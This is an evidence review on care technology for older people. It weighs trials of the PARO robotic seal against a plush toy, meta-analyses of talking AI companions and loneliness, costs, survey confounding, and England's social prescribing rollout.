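The toy group shows how much of PARO's effect came from other things, such as having a visitor or a soft animal in one's lap. At week 10, the toy's estimated effect was about 80% of the robot's for agitation observed on video, roughly 70% for agitation rated by staff and 45% for pleasure. If the trial had compared PARO only with usual care, the researchers would have correctly reported that the robot made people calmer and gave them more pleasure, and a care home might reasonably have concluded that it needed the robot.

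The last column of the table compares the robot directly with the toy, and its intervals all include zero except those for looking and talking. In the first two columns, the robot's effects on pleasure and video agitation were significant and the toy's were not, but this does not show that the robot's effects were significantly different from the toy's. The toy's effect on agitation only just missed significance.

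But those intervals are wide, so the trial did not prove that the toy is as good as the robot. On agitation measured from video, the robot could be anywhere from 4 points worse than the toy to 6.5 points better, and 6.5 points is more than its estimated advantage over usual care. Moyle and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that a soft toy may be used effectively where money is short, which seems right.

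An agency needs to see the robot compared with both usual care and a toy. If holding a toy seal calms people, then the toy is itself a treatment, and a robot that only matches it still does some good. That matters to an agency that currently offers nothing, and the comparison with usual care shows whether the robot as a whole helps. The comparison with the toy shows whether the expensive robotic parts add any benefit, which the agency needs to know when deciding what to buy.

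Few studies compare a robot with a simpler object such as a stuffed toy. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a study of 30 residents in which some had PARO, a robotic seal, and others had a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to PARO than to the lion, but in both groups they interacted more with staff. The lion therefore seems to have been enough to start a conversation between people.

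Some recent trials still don't compare the robot with a plush toy. Sarasota Memorial Hospital in Florida gave about half of a group of patients with mild to moderate dementia a robotic cat or dog, and the rest had standard care. In a press release, *Innovative Trial Using Robotic Pets Enhances Dementia Care, Patient Outcomes at SMH* (2026), the hospital credits the pets with shorter stays and more discharges home but gives no figures. The release also leaves out delirium scores, the first outcome listed in the trial's registration, Sarasota Memorial Health Care System's *assessing the effects of robotic pets on patients with dementia*. The patients chose a pet, kept it for the whole stay and took it home. They could have done the same with a plush cat, so the trial can't show whether the robotics made a difference.

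A pilot trial of robot pets for older people living at home had the same gap. According to Psychiatric News' *robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults*, its researchers suggested that a future study compare the robot with a simple stuffed animal. They also interviewed only the caregivers, not the older people.

### What the robot and the toy cost

In an economic evaluation alongside the Australian trial, PARO cost A$50.47 more per resident than usual care over the ten weeks, and the toy cost A$37.26 more. The researchers divided these costs by the reduction in the staff-rated agitation score and found that each point averted cost A$13.01 with the robot and A$12.85 with the toy. They considered both cheap compared with group activities and sensory therapies.

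The two ratios are almost the same because the robot had both a higher cost and a larger estimated effect. The figures imply a reduction in agitation of about 3.9 points for the robot and 2.9 for the toy, so the robot's extra point cost about A$13.50. However, the differences in agitation were not statistically significant, so the cost is fairly certain but the benefit might be zero. If the robot reduces agitation no more than the toy does, the additional A$13 per resident buys no benefit that the staff scale can measure.

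These low costs depend on sharing. A PARO costs about £5,000, according to *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, a report on a British trial of cheaper robotic cats and dogs. It can work out at A$50 a resident only if many people take turns with it over a long period. A companion for someone who lives alone cannot be shared like this. At New York's rate of roughly US$1,680 over two years, ten weeks of ElliQ costs about US$160 per person, though the device is available all day rather than for 45 minutes a week.

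### Newer trials in group homes and hospitals

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more time with PARO, a robotic seal, would help people with dementia in six Japanese group homes. Staff put the robot on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, for a month. Every four or five participants shared one robot. Staff announced that PARO had arrived, then stepped in only if someone monopolised it.

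The researchers analysed 85 people, 53 in the once-weekly group and 32 in the thrice-weekly group. Care workers used a 12-item questionnaire to rate how severe each symptom was and how much strain it caused them. Strain fell by 3.29 points more in the thrice-weekly group (confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Symptom severity also fell by 1.98 points more in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant, with an interval from a 4.10-point larger fall to a 0.15-point smaller one.

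This is weak evidence at most. Covid-19 ended the trial early, well short of its target of 147 people, which left it with a 59% chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. Average carer burden also differed widely between the groups at the start, at 9.5 in the once-weekly group and 5.8 in the thrice-weekly group. The questionnaire produced two outcomes, so a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.025, and the p-value for carer burden was 0.030. The chief care worker who supplied the ratings would also have known how often the robot was used.

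Every group had a robot, because Inoue and colleagues thought earlier studies had established that PARO works. The trial therefore cannot show whether the homes that held sessions three times a week benefited from PARO or from two more hours a week in which residents had something to do together. A toy seal or a box of old photographs might have had the same effect on the care workers. PARO's developer is a co-author, though he took no part in choosing sites or in collecting or analysing data.

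An American hospital trial used a tougher control, the same amount of attention from a person. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, gave 45 patients with dementia, delirium or both an hour with PARO on each of two days. The other 42 were the control group. According to the trial's registration, *The Use of PARO to Decrease Agitation in Persons With Dementia* (2018), a researcher sat with each of these patients in their room for an hour.

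Both groups began with an agitation score of a little over 9. After 20 minutes it had dropped to 3.9 with PARO and 7.0 with a researcher sitting by the bed, a significant difference. But the control group's 2.4-point fall was nearly half of the 5.4-point fall with PARO. Without a control group, the whole fall would have been attributed to the robot. Agitation remained lower with PARO for the rest of the hour, but not significantly. Pain scores were lower with PARO at 20 and 60 minutes on the first day, but there were no such differences on the second. These results are not evidence of a lasting effect, though 20 calmer minutes may still be useful in a hospital, for instance while a nurse changes a dressing.

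### The evidence taken together

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, found that robots modestly reduced agitation in people with dementia. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) found an effect size of 0.37 in favour of robotic pets, from three trials with 214 people. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found 0.36, from four trials. On the staff scale in the Australian trial, where scores had a standard deviation of about 10, that would be 3 or 4 points, equivalent to three or four of the 14 behaviours each moving one step on a five-step scale. Anxiety also improved in the analysis by Fan and colleagues, though that result came from only two trials. Depression, quality of life, cognition and overall neuropsychiatric symptoms (a group that includes delusions, apathy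 and agitation) did not change significantly.

Fan and colleagues included only trials whose control group received standard treatment, so they estimated what a robot adds to usual care. Their result is consistent with the Australian finding that a toy may provide much of the same benefit.

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, are more cautious. They searched up to April 2026 and included 34 randomised studies with 2,476 participants, some of them children. Their estimate for agitation was 0.32, close to the earlier ones, but its confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.71. The two reviews pooled partly different trials and calculated uncertainty differently. It is hard to know from only four trials how much results vary from one place to another, and Kim and Jeon's method widens the interval to allow for this. That makes theirs the safer figure for an agency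 to plan with.

Only one of the seven outcomes Kim and Jeon analysed, neuropsychiatric symptoms, improved significantly, with an effect size of 0.44. When they removed the six trials one at a time, this result lost significance in five cases. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.42 to 1.30, so a care home that bought a robot might see a large benefit, none or some harm. Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of the evidence as low for this outcome and very low for the other six, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

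Some trials also produced several papers, so an official who counted papers would overestimate the number of trials. Kim and Jeon found that four publications drew on the same 415 Australian residents, and three on one group of Norwegian residents.

Loneliness is not among the seven outcomes. *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, from New Zealand, is one of the few PARO trials that measured it. Lu and colleagues list 17 residents in each group. The PARO group spent an hour with the robot twice a week for 12 weeks, while the control group did crafts, watched films or played bingo. Loneliness fell in the PARO group compared with the control group, though Lu and colleagues describe the change as slight. Residents also touched and talked to PARO more than they did the home's dog, and more of them joined in conversations about the robot than about the dog. Part of the benefit may have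 come from those conversations.

### From a silent seal to a talking companion

The effect sizes do not apply to AI companions. Most of the PARO participants had dementia, which New York's screening for ElliQ excludes, and lived among staff and other residents. Only two of the 34 studies that Kim and Jeon reviewed took place at home or in the community. The main outcome was usually agitation or mood, but an agency serving people who live alone would want to know about loneliness. A robot seal in a common room also gives residents something to talk about with each other, which a device in the home of someone who lives alone cannot do.

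The devices also work in different ways. Kim and Jeon class PARO, a robotic seal, as mainly tactile, separate from humanoid robots that use speech and gestures. A woman with severe dementia can enjoy stroking the seal without following a conversation, while a widower with a clear mind may get nothing from it but benefit a good deal from being asked how he slept. In a trial of a talking robot for people like him, a toy would be too weak a comparison, and a weekly phone call would be fairer.

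Trials have not shown whether talking robots work better than animal ones. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between animal and humanoid robots for the outcomes they could compare, but their conclusion that a robot's appearance has no effect is too strong. Their estimates for depression were a reduction of 0.30 with animal robots and a slight increase of 0.07 with humanoid ones, with intervals too wide to rule out a real difference in either direction. A Spanish trial tested both kinds in the same nursing homes, with 33 residents using PARO, 30 using the talking humanoid NAO and 38 having their usual therapies. Lu and colleagues report that it found less apathy and more irritability, but no overall effect on quality of life or neuropsychiatric symptoms. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed anything short of a large difference.

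The toy comparison applies most directly to Hyodol, a soft, talking doll. Some of the comfort it gives may come from having something to hold and look after. Researchers could test this by giving some people the same doll with its voice switched off, much as Moyle and colleagues did with the seal. The same test would not work for ElliQ, a lamp-like device that people would have no reason to want with its functions switched off.

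The Australian result is another reason to be wary of usage figures. The clearest effect of PARO's electronics was that people looked at the seal more, but after ten weeks they showed no detectable gain in calm or pleasure over people given the toy. A talking companion may well be different, because conversation can be a benefit in itself.

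## What have studies of talking AI companions found?

There is less trial evidence for talking companions than for PARO. Two 2026 reviews that pooled the studies also seem to contradict each other, so an agency could cite either one to support a decision it had already made. Satake and colleagues found that older people became less lonely after they started using a conversational agent. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect on loneliness.

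### How the two reviews measured improvement

Satake and colleagues reviewed 17 studies published up to November 2024, all of people without cognitive impairment. Nine studies used robots, and eight used smart speakers, chatbots or on-screen characters. Most groups were small, with a median of 18 people. Few studies had a usable comparison group (the paper gives the number as both five and six), so the researchers measured how much each group changed between the first questionnaire and the last.

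Gou and colleagues searched a year later and accepted only randomised trials. They found eight, with 611 participants in total, some of whom had dementia. They compared the average scores of the device and control groups at the end of each trial.

The table gives both reviews' results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means that people got better.

| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
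|---|---|---|
| Studies | 17, of any design | 8, all randomised |
| Comparison | The same people before and after | Device group and control group afterwards |
| Loneliness | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), 10 studies | 0.67 (−1.23 to 2.57), 3 trials |
| Depression | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.60), 9 studies | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.48), 7 trials |

The two columns are roughly on the same scale. Satake and colleagues divided each change by the standard deviation of the changes, which depends on the correlation between people's first and last scores. No study reported that correlation, so they assumed it was 0.5, which makes the standard deviation of the changes equal to that of the scores themselves. Assuming 0.3 or 0.7 made little difference to the results.

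On loneliness, then, the review with the discouraging conclusion has the larger estimate. Its interval is so wide that the estimate means very little.

The interval in the first column is much narrower, but it describes change over time from any cause. Regression to the mean alone could produce a gain of 0.35 in a study that recruited lonely people. None of the ten studies found that loneliness got worse, but politeness and natural recovery also push scores towards improvement. The 17 studies averaged 4.1 on a nine-point quality scale, and only one was rated high quality. Satake and colleagues urge caution about the size of the gains, noting that the few controlled trials found only small differences between groups.

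The review also found a larger improvement in loneliness with robots (0.48) than with speakers and chatbots, which have no body (0.27). This doesn't show that a body helps, because the interval for robots runs from 0.02 to 0.94. The interval for speakers and chatbots is much narrower, from 0.17 to 0.37, probably because of one study of 291 older people in South Korea who lived alone and had AI speakers, the largest group in the review. An interval that narrow requires about 400 people, so this group's change over time probably accounts for around 70% of the result for speakers and chatbots.

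### Why the results look so different

Control groups explain part of the difference. The estimate for depression falls from 0.46 in the before-and-after studies to 0.25 in the randomised trials, as expected if some people would have improved anyway. The drop does not measure that improvement precisely, because the two reviews also covered different people and devices.

For loneliness, the main problem is that Gou and colleagues had only three trials, with 95 people in the device groups and 95 in the control groups, and the trials disagreed. They estimated that 89% of the variation among the three results came from real differences between the trials rather than chance. Suppose three equally weighted trials found improvements of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The average would be 0.67, and an interval that allows for the difficulty of estimating the spread from three results would run from about −1.2 to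 2.6, almost exactly the interval the review reports. "No significant effect" here means that three dissimilar trials cannot settle the question, so it is not evidence that companions fail to relieve loneliness.

The third reason is what each team counted as AI. The table lists the eight randomised trials.

| What people used | Country | Participants | Outcomes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive training software | Spain | 142 healthy older adults | Depression |
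| Humanoid robot Sil-Bot, in a cognitive training course | South Korea | 135 people with mild cognitive impairment | Depression |
| Robotic seal PARO, in groups | Taiwan | 118 people with mild dementia | Depression, loneliness |
| Social robot PIO | South Korea | 66 people with dementia | Depression |
| Amazon's voice assistant Alexa | United States | 50 people living alone with chronic pain | Depression, loneliness |
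| Robotic seal PARO, individually | Australia | 43 people with dementia and chronic pain | Depression |
| Humanoid robot Pepper | England and Japan | 33 care home residents | Loneliness |
| Robotic seal PARO, at day care and at home | New Zealand | 24 people with dementia | Depression |

The largest trial tested computer exercises. Gou and colleagues meant to exclude rule-based systems that do not adapt to the user, but they describe the exercise program only as interactive software with "structured task progression". Three trials used PARO, a robotic seal that does not talk. Only the Alexa and Pepper trials tested something close to what New York or a Korean district would call an AI companion.

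This matters most for depression, where the review's results are encouraging. When Gou and colleagues separated the trials by purpose, cognitive training improved depression by 0.40 (0.19 to 0.62), while companionship devices improved it by 0.07 (−0.33 to 0.47). The benefit reported in the abstract seems to come mainly from training programmes. Companionship devices might still have a worthwhile effect, since the interval reaches 0.47, but an agency cannot cite the review as evidence that they do.

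### The three loneliness trials

*Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* (Shade, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Alexa trial, which recruited people aged 60 or over who lived alone and had chronic muscle or joint pain. Everyone received an Echo Dot, a small smart speaker, and was asked to say "Alexa, start my routine" every morning and evening for 12 weeks. For 24 people, the routine was a general greeting followed by meditation, a game, music and jokes. The other 26 had a personalised version that greeted them by name, matched the meditation to their pain and played music they liked.

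Both groups therefore had the device. The trial's registration, the University of Nebraska's *The Loneliness Epidemic Tailoring Interventions to Reduce Loneliness and Pain* (2022), labels both arms experimental. Gou and colleagues used the standard group as the control, so they measured what personalisation adds to a smart speaker, which is a reasonable question but not the subject of their review. If Alexa had reduced loneliness equally in both groups, the trial would have contributed an effect of zero to their review.

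USC's *AI Useful in Helping Older Adults who Experience Pain and Depression* (2025), a summary of the results, reports that loneliness and depression fell in both groups. It suggests that personalisation helped more with loneliness but gives no figures. Both groups had a speaker, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Alexa. Participants also received two $25 gift cards and kept the device, which may have led them to give more favourable answers.

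An early report on what appears to be the same trial shows how unstable results from small samples are. Shade, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Voice Assistant Routines*, had data on 37 people. Those with personalised routines had started an average of 50 morning sessions, compared with 16 in the standard group. With all 50 participants, the averages were 62 and 49, so the gap had shrunk from 34 sessions to 13. The full trial was still smaller than the 59 people the researchers had calculated they needed.

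The Taiwanese trial supplied most of the loneliness data. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of a Group-Based Personal Assistive RObot (PARO) Robot Intervention*, recruited people with mild dementia from four day care centres. The PARO group met with the robotic seal for half an hour a week over six weeks, and the researchers measured loneliness before the sessions, at the end and a month later. Because participants used the seal in the company of others, the result doesn't show whether a device that talks to someone alone at home would reduce loneliness.

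*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, a four-foot humanoid robot, in the rooms of care home residents for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. Pepper talked with residents, played music, videos and games, and could call their relatives. One version started with information about the resident's culture, so it might ask an English resident about football or the Second World War. The other started with more random guesses about the resident's interests, such as sumo wrestling, and learned from the answers. A third group had no robot.

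The table gives average loneliness on an eight-question version of the UCLA scale, which runs from 8 to 32.

| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with cultural knowledge | 12 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Robot without it | 11 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| No robot | 10 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

None of the differences between groups was significant. The table also shows a weakness in the pooling by Gou and colleagues, who compared only the final scores. At the end, the first group was 2.2 points less lonely than the group with no robot, but it had been 0.8 points less lonely before anyone met Pepper, so more than a third of the gap was there at the start. Random assignment would even this out in a large trial, but it often doesn't with 12 people in one group and 10 in the other.

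Emotional wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 100, did differ significantly, rising from 83 to 89 with the culturally informed robot and falling from 83 to 68 with no robot. Most of that difference comes from the fall in the group without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get one. An agency that ran a trial with an untreated control group could make its device look good in the same way.

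Only 33 of the 99 eligible residents completed the trial. The most common reason for declining was being too tired. Participants were presumably among the more energetic and curious residents, so the result may not hold for those staff worry about most.

The loneliness analysis pooled 190 people, with 118 from the PARO trial, 50 from the trial where everyone had Alexa, and the remaining 22 from the Pepper trial. Only the Pepper trial compared a talking machine with no machine, and 12 of its participants used Pepper for two weeks.

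### Other comparisons

Studies outside that pool have similar gaps. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a systematic review, describes a comparison of voice assistants with and without screens. Loneliness fell by a median of 0.45 points in the screen group and 0.15 in the audio-only group, from an overall average of 1.85. The difference was significant, so a screen may help, perhaps because it gives people more to do. But both groups had an assistant, so the study does not show whether having one is better than having none.

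In Thailand, 22 older people used a chatbot called Ai-Aun for 15 days, and their mental health scores improved more than those of 22 people who did not use it. Bond, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?*, class the study as quasi-experimental, meaning that people were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed from the start.

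Reviewers of loneliness programmes in general have found few studies of talking AI companions to include. The systematic review *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* lists one study under AI, in which people aged 75 or over reported significantly less loneliness after using an Amazon Echo.

### Scripted companions and large language models

Almost all of this evidence concerns devices that follow scripts or choose from prepared material. An Alexa routine plays a fixed sequence. Pepper picked topics from a database and narrowed them down as it learned what the resident liked. A companion built on an LLM composes each reply during the conversation, so it can respond to whatever someone says about a late husband, but nobody has checked those replies in advance.

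Only one of the 17 studies in the review by Satake and colleagues used an LLM, comparing ChatGPT with mindfulness. The reviewers had to leave it out of the pooled estimates because it did not report the group averages they needed, so the estimates of 0.35 for loneliness and 0.46 for depression include no LLM data. None of the trials that Gou and colleagues pooled appears to have used an LLM either.

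Gou and colleagues suggest that companionship devices did little for depression because AI systems cannot easily reproduce empathy. That may have been true of Alexa routines and pet robots, but their trials cannot show whether it is true of LLMs, which are much better at sounding as though they understand.

Agencies are already buying the newer kind of companion, including ElliQ and Hyodol, but the pooled studies they might cite in support of these devices tested an older technology.

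People also use the newer systems differently. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, report that when developers upgraded one system for care home residents to GPT-3.5, the average session became about 18 times longer. Longer sessions are not a benefit in themselves, but after a change that large, agencies cannot assume that the benefits or harms of the scripted version carry over. An LLM companion might relieve loneliness that a scripted one cannot, or it might take up much more of a person's day.

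Studies of LLM companions with older people have so far been small and have mostly tested whether the technology works and people accept it:

- **MindTalker** is a GPT-4 companion that its developers designed with therapists. Eight people with early-stage dementia used it for about a month. Omidi and colleagues report that participants enjoyed the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and stressed that it could not replace people.
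- **GRACE** is a voice assistant for delivering cognitive exercises, which Vinay and colleagues (2025) built in both a rule-based and an LLM version. Older adults received it well but wanted more personalisation, faster replies and a better voice. The team has yet to test it with people at risk of dementia.
- **An AI telephone companion** was the subject of a study in American long-term care, *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025). The researchers approached 33 residents and enrolled 28, a good take-up rate, but a feasibility study of this size cannot show whether the calls reduced loneliness.

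Omidi and colleagues also describe a 2026 systematic review of 40 studies of conversational AI for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Eight were randomised trials, and the reviewers found no adequately powered trial that compared an LLM system with usual care.

Speech recognition is a particular obstacle for people with dementia. In a test with 83 older adults, OpenAI's Whisper, a program that turns speech into text, got about 21% of words wrong for speakers with dementia and 8% for those without cognitive impairment. The error rate for people with mild cognitive impairment did not differ significantly from the rate for people with none, so a companion that works for them could still fail as their condition progresses. An LLM can reply fluently to an incorrect transcript, and the user may not notice the error.

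### Trials under way

Several registered trials would add proper control groups, regardless of how the device generates speech. The Lady Davis Institute's *Humanoid robot vs treatment as usual for loneliness* describes a plan to randomise 74 lonely residents of three Montreal care homes. Half would have two sessions a week for eight weeks with a robot called Grace (unrelated to the voice assistant), and the rest would receive usual care. People with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia can take part if they can consent.

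The trial in *Use of a voice assistant to improve mental health in older people* has places for 80 participants. Half would use an assistant called DIAL for four weeks, and the others would receive nothing. A third trial tests the Kebbi robot in people with mild dementia. According to Epistemonikos' *Impacts of Kebbi Robot Intervention for Older Adults with Mild Dementia* (2024), participants either have three half-hour sessions a week for 12 weeks or continue their usual activities. The researchers will measure loneliness, as well as social isolation using a short questionnaire called the Friendship Scale, and will repeat both measures a month after the sessions end.

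The first two trials are probably too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size. That is about 130 per group for an effect of 0.35, the before-and-after figure for loneliness, and about 256 for an effect of 0.25. The Montreal trial has 37 per group, so it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 or more, which is larger than any companion is likely to have. The robot may have helped even if the result is not significant. A significant result would probably overstate the effect, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small trial.

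### What surveys of users can and cannot show

Observational studies are larger and show how people use companions in ordinary life. Unlike before-and-after studies, though, they have the problem that people choose whether to use the device, and loneliness is one reason they might choose it.

Suppose 100 older people score 7 on a loneliness scale, where higher scores mean more loneliness, and another 100 score 4. Sixty people from the lonelier group and 20 from the other start using an AI companion, which lowers each user's score by one point. The users now average 5.25 and the non-users 5.0. A survey would find the users slightly lonelier, and a newspaper might report that AI companions make people lonely, although the companion made every user less lonely.

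Differences in who uses a companion can also make it look better than it is. People who are confident with technology, better educated or more outgoing may find it easier to start using one, and the same traits may make them less lonely. In the Alexa trial, Shade and colleagues found that more extraverted participants started their routines more often.

A recent survey from southern China shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou between March and May 2026. In the past three months, 168 of them (39%) had used a chatbot for company, to share their day or to talk about their feelings. Most used Doubao, an ordinary chatbot app.

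The users had fewer human ties than the non-users (an average of 14.4 against 16.6 out of 30 on the Lubben scale) but were less lonely (5.0 against 5.9 on the three-question UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9). After adjustment for age, education, health, bereavement, confidence with smartphones and other circumstances, the loneliness gap was about 1.2 points for people with an average number of ties, 1.6 for those with fewer and 0.7 for those with more.

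Chatbots could plausibly make up for a lack of company, and do so more for people who have fewer others to talk to. But the 1.2-point difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, twice the before-and-after gain in the review by Satake and colleagues, and that gain itself probably overstates the effect. Some of the difference is likely to reflect who chose to use a chatbot. The users were better educated and more confident with their phones, and they may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how lonely they were before they started. The smaller difference among well-connected people may also be partly an artefact, since they were less lonely to begin with and had less room to score lower.

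Chen and colleagues measured dependence by asking the 168 users how far they agreed with four statements, including "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI". Each extra point of dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher. How often people used the chatbot had no clear relationship with loneliness. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether dependence makes people lonelier or lonely people come to depend on the chatbot. The researchers wrote the four statements themselves and have not yet validated them, so an agency should not use the score to label anyone as dependent.

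Studies that follow people over time can also be misleading. Satake and colleagues describe a study of voice assistants in which lonelier participants were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who greeted it later became less lonely. Treating the device as company may have helped them, but the loneliest people also had the most room to improve, so greetings would have predicted improvement even if they had no effect. A similar doubt applies to a study of Hyodol among socially isolated Korean Americans. Participants called the doll a "grandchild" or "companion" without prompting, and Satake and colleagues suggest that this may have increased the benefit. It is equally possible that people who were already feeling better were more playful with it.

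Observational data can still help an agency plan. The Guangzhou survey suggests including people with few human ties in a trial, since they showed the largest gap. About a quarter of users had help operating the app, which indicates how much support users will need. The survey also exposes a problem for control groups, because if two in five older people in some places already talk to a free chatbot for company, many of those assigned to "no companion" will have one anyway. A trial that does not measure this will underestimate what a companion does for someone who has none.

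## What does social prescribing show about human alternatives?

Most trials of AI companions compare a device with nothing or with another device. But an agency that spends $700,000 a year on robots could instead pay people to connect lonely people with others. Social prescribing, the referral of people with social needs to community activities, is the best-known policy of this kind. It is also a precedent for what New York and the Korean districts are doing, because England promised it to every patient before researchers had good evidence that it relieved loneliness.

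### How social prescribing works

In England, social prescribing usually starts in a general practice. When a doctor or nurse sees that a patient's problems are partly social, perhaps because of bereavement or debt, they refer the patient to a link worker, a paid worker who knows what is available locally. Patients can also refer themselves. According to *The impact of social prescribing on well-being outcomes in a nationwide analysis*, the patient and link worker draw up a plan based on what the patient values and needs. The link worker then connects the patient with existing activities, such as music, gardening, volunteering or exercise, or with support services.

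Social prescribing varies in how much support it gives. In signposting, someone tells the person what is available nearby but gives no further help. In a facilitated programme, trained leaders run a group for a set number of weeks.

A referral can relieve loneliness only if the person goes to the activity and gets on with the people there. *Psychological Frailty in Later Life*, a 2026 review, lists common obstacles, including transport, cost, poor hearing, caring responsibilities and fear of unfamiliar groups. It argues that a referral does not count as an intervention without a good match, practical access and follow-up. A talking device in the living room avoids most of these obstacles, which is an advantage for someone who cannot easily leave the house.

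### England's national rollout

In 2019 the National Health Service (NHS) committed to recruiting 1,000 link workers by 2021. It later promised that every patient in England would have access to one by 2022. The money went to primary care networks, which are groups of general practices with about 50,000 patients on average, and each network decided how many link workers to hire.

Some networks therefore hired many more link workers than others. In *Impact of the rollout of the national social prescribing link worker programme*, Wilding, Agboraw and colleagues (2025) used this variation to look for effects, comparing the number of link workers in each network with 4.1 million responses to an annual patient survey between 2018 and 2023. The table shows the change associated with one more full-time link worker per 50,000 patients. An odds ratio above 1 means that favourable answers were more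 common where there were more link workers.

| Outcome | Who was asked | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about managing a long-term condition | People with such a condition | 1.006 (1.001 to 1.010) | 0.07 |
| Enough support from local services | People with such a condition | 1.005 (1.001 to 1.008) | 0.11 |
| Mental health needs understood | People with mental health needs | 1.012 (1.003 to 1.021) | 0.14 |
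| Good experience of the general practice | Everyone | 1.015 (1.004 to 1.027) | 0.21 |
| Not feeling isolated from others | Everyone | 1.001 (0.996 to 1.005) | 0.01 |

Four outcomes improved slightly, and isolation did not change. Any gains would look tiny because one link worker can meet only a small fraction of 50,000 people, so the number of people each worker might have helped is a more useful measure. About 8% of respondents said they had felt isolated. At that rate, the confidence interval for isolation runs from about 15 more isolated people per link worker to about 18 fewer.

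Ireland plans for each link worker to see 100 people a year. If English link workers saw the same number, the interval would be consistent with each of them ending isolation for ten people a year, but not for more than about 18. Many agencies would consider ten a good result.

The survey may also have missed some benefits because its question covered any feelings of isolation in the past 12 months. A widower who joined a walking group in September and felt much better by Christmas could still truthfully say yes in January. The survey provides no evidence that the rollout reduced isolation in England, but it also does not show that link workers fail the lonely people they meet.

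The four positive results have a different weakness, because a well-run network probably finds it easier to recruit link workers and also gives its patients a better experience for other reasons. Wilding and colleagues adjusted for factors including patients' age, ethnicity, employment and local deprivation, and the results held when they accounted for other new staff. But they estimate that each link worker is associated with 104 more people reporting a good experience of their practice, as many as an Irish link worker would see in a year. Link workers might do this by freeing doctors' time, but differences between networks seem at least as likely to explain it.

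Wilding and colleagues' conclusion that the rollout has had its intended outcomes is generous. One of the NHS's four stated aims was to make people more connected and less isolated or lonely, but isolation was the only outcome that did not change.

England could have learned more at little extra cost by randomly choosing which networks received money first. New York could have done the same with its robots.

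### Smaller studies of link workers

According to Wilding and colleagues, the few well-conducted evaluations of social prescribing have not yet shown better health or wellbeing. An Irish trial suggests why good evidence is hard to collect (Kiely, Hobbins and colleagues, 2024, *An exploratory randomised trial investigating feasibility, potential impact and cost effectiveness*). The researchers based the service on a link worker programme in deprived parts of Glasgow and placed ten link workers in 13 general practices in poor urban areas. Patients with at least two long-term conditions had a one-hour assessment, then a month of support in finding and using local services.

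The trial ran from July 2020 to January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. For six weeks, people could not travel more than five kilometres from home and most amenities were closed, so link workers had few places to refer patients. The researchers aimed to recruit 600 patients but recruited 251 and randomised 240.

After a month, the link worker group scored 0.01 higher than the control group on the EQ-5D quality-of-life scale, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.09. This does not settle much, because the interval includes 0.07, the difference in Barcelona between people whose loneliness had eased and those who were still lonely. The result for anxiety and depression is more informative, because the difference was 0.05 points and the interval excludes anything larger than about three quarters of a point. A month of link worker support during a lockdown did not noticeably improve people's mood.

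The trial did not include a loneliness scale, and it excluded people too cognitively impaired to give informed consent. Kiely and colleagues estimated a 79% chance that link workers would be cost-effective if they worked at full capacity outside a pandemic. That estimate depends on using a measure of capability instead of health, and on small differences that could be due to chance.

*A controlled evaluation of social prescribing on loneliness for adults in Queensland* compared people in a social prescribing programme with patients receiving their doctor's usual treatment, and the results depended on how loneliness was measured. On a direct measure, the social prescribing group improved by 1.24 standard deviations in eight weeks, while the comparison group got worse by 0.46. On an eight-question version of the UCLA scale, the social prescribing group improved by 0.20 and the comparison group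 by 0.12, and the difference was not significant.

An agency that had used only the direct measure would have reported a very large effect. People who have spent two months with a friendly link worker may want to report that they are less lonely, and the direct measure makes this easy. It might also detect something that the eight questions miss. But the social prescribing group was lonelier on the UCLA scale at the start, so it would probably have improved more anyway through regression to the mean.

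Reviews cannot resolve this, because most of the studies they cover have no comparison group. SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses methods in health and social care, looked for reviews of social prescribing and loneliness among people under 60. Its *Effekter av social förskrivning på ensamhet* identifies five but does not report their results, because SBU judged all of them too likely to mislead. In one of the five, 24 of the 26 relevant studies only measured people before and after social prescribing. SBU stresses that this does not mean social prescribing has no effect.

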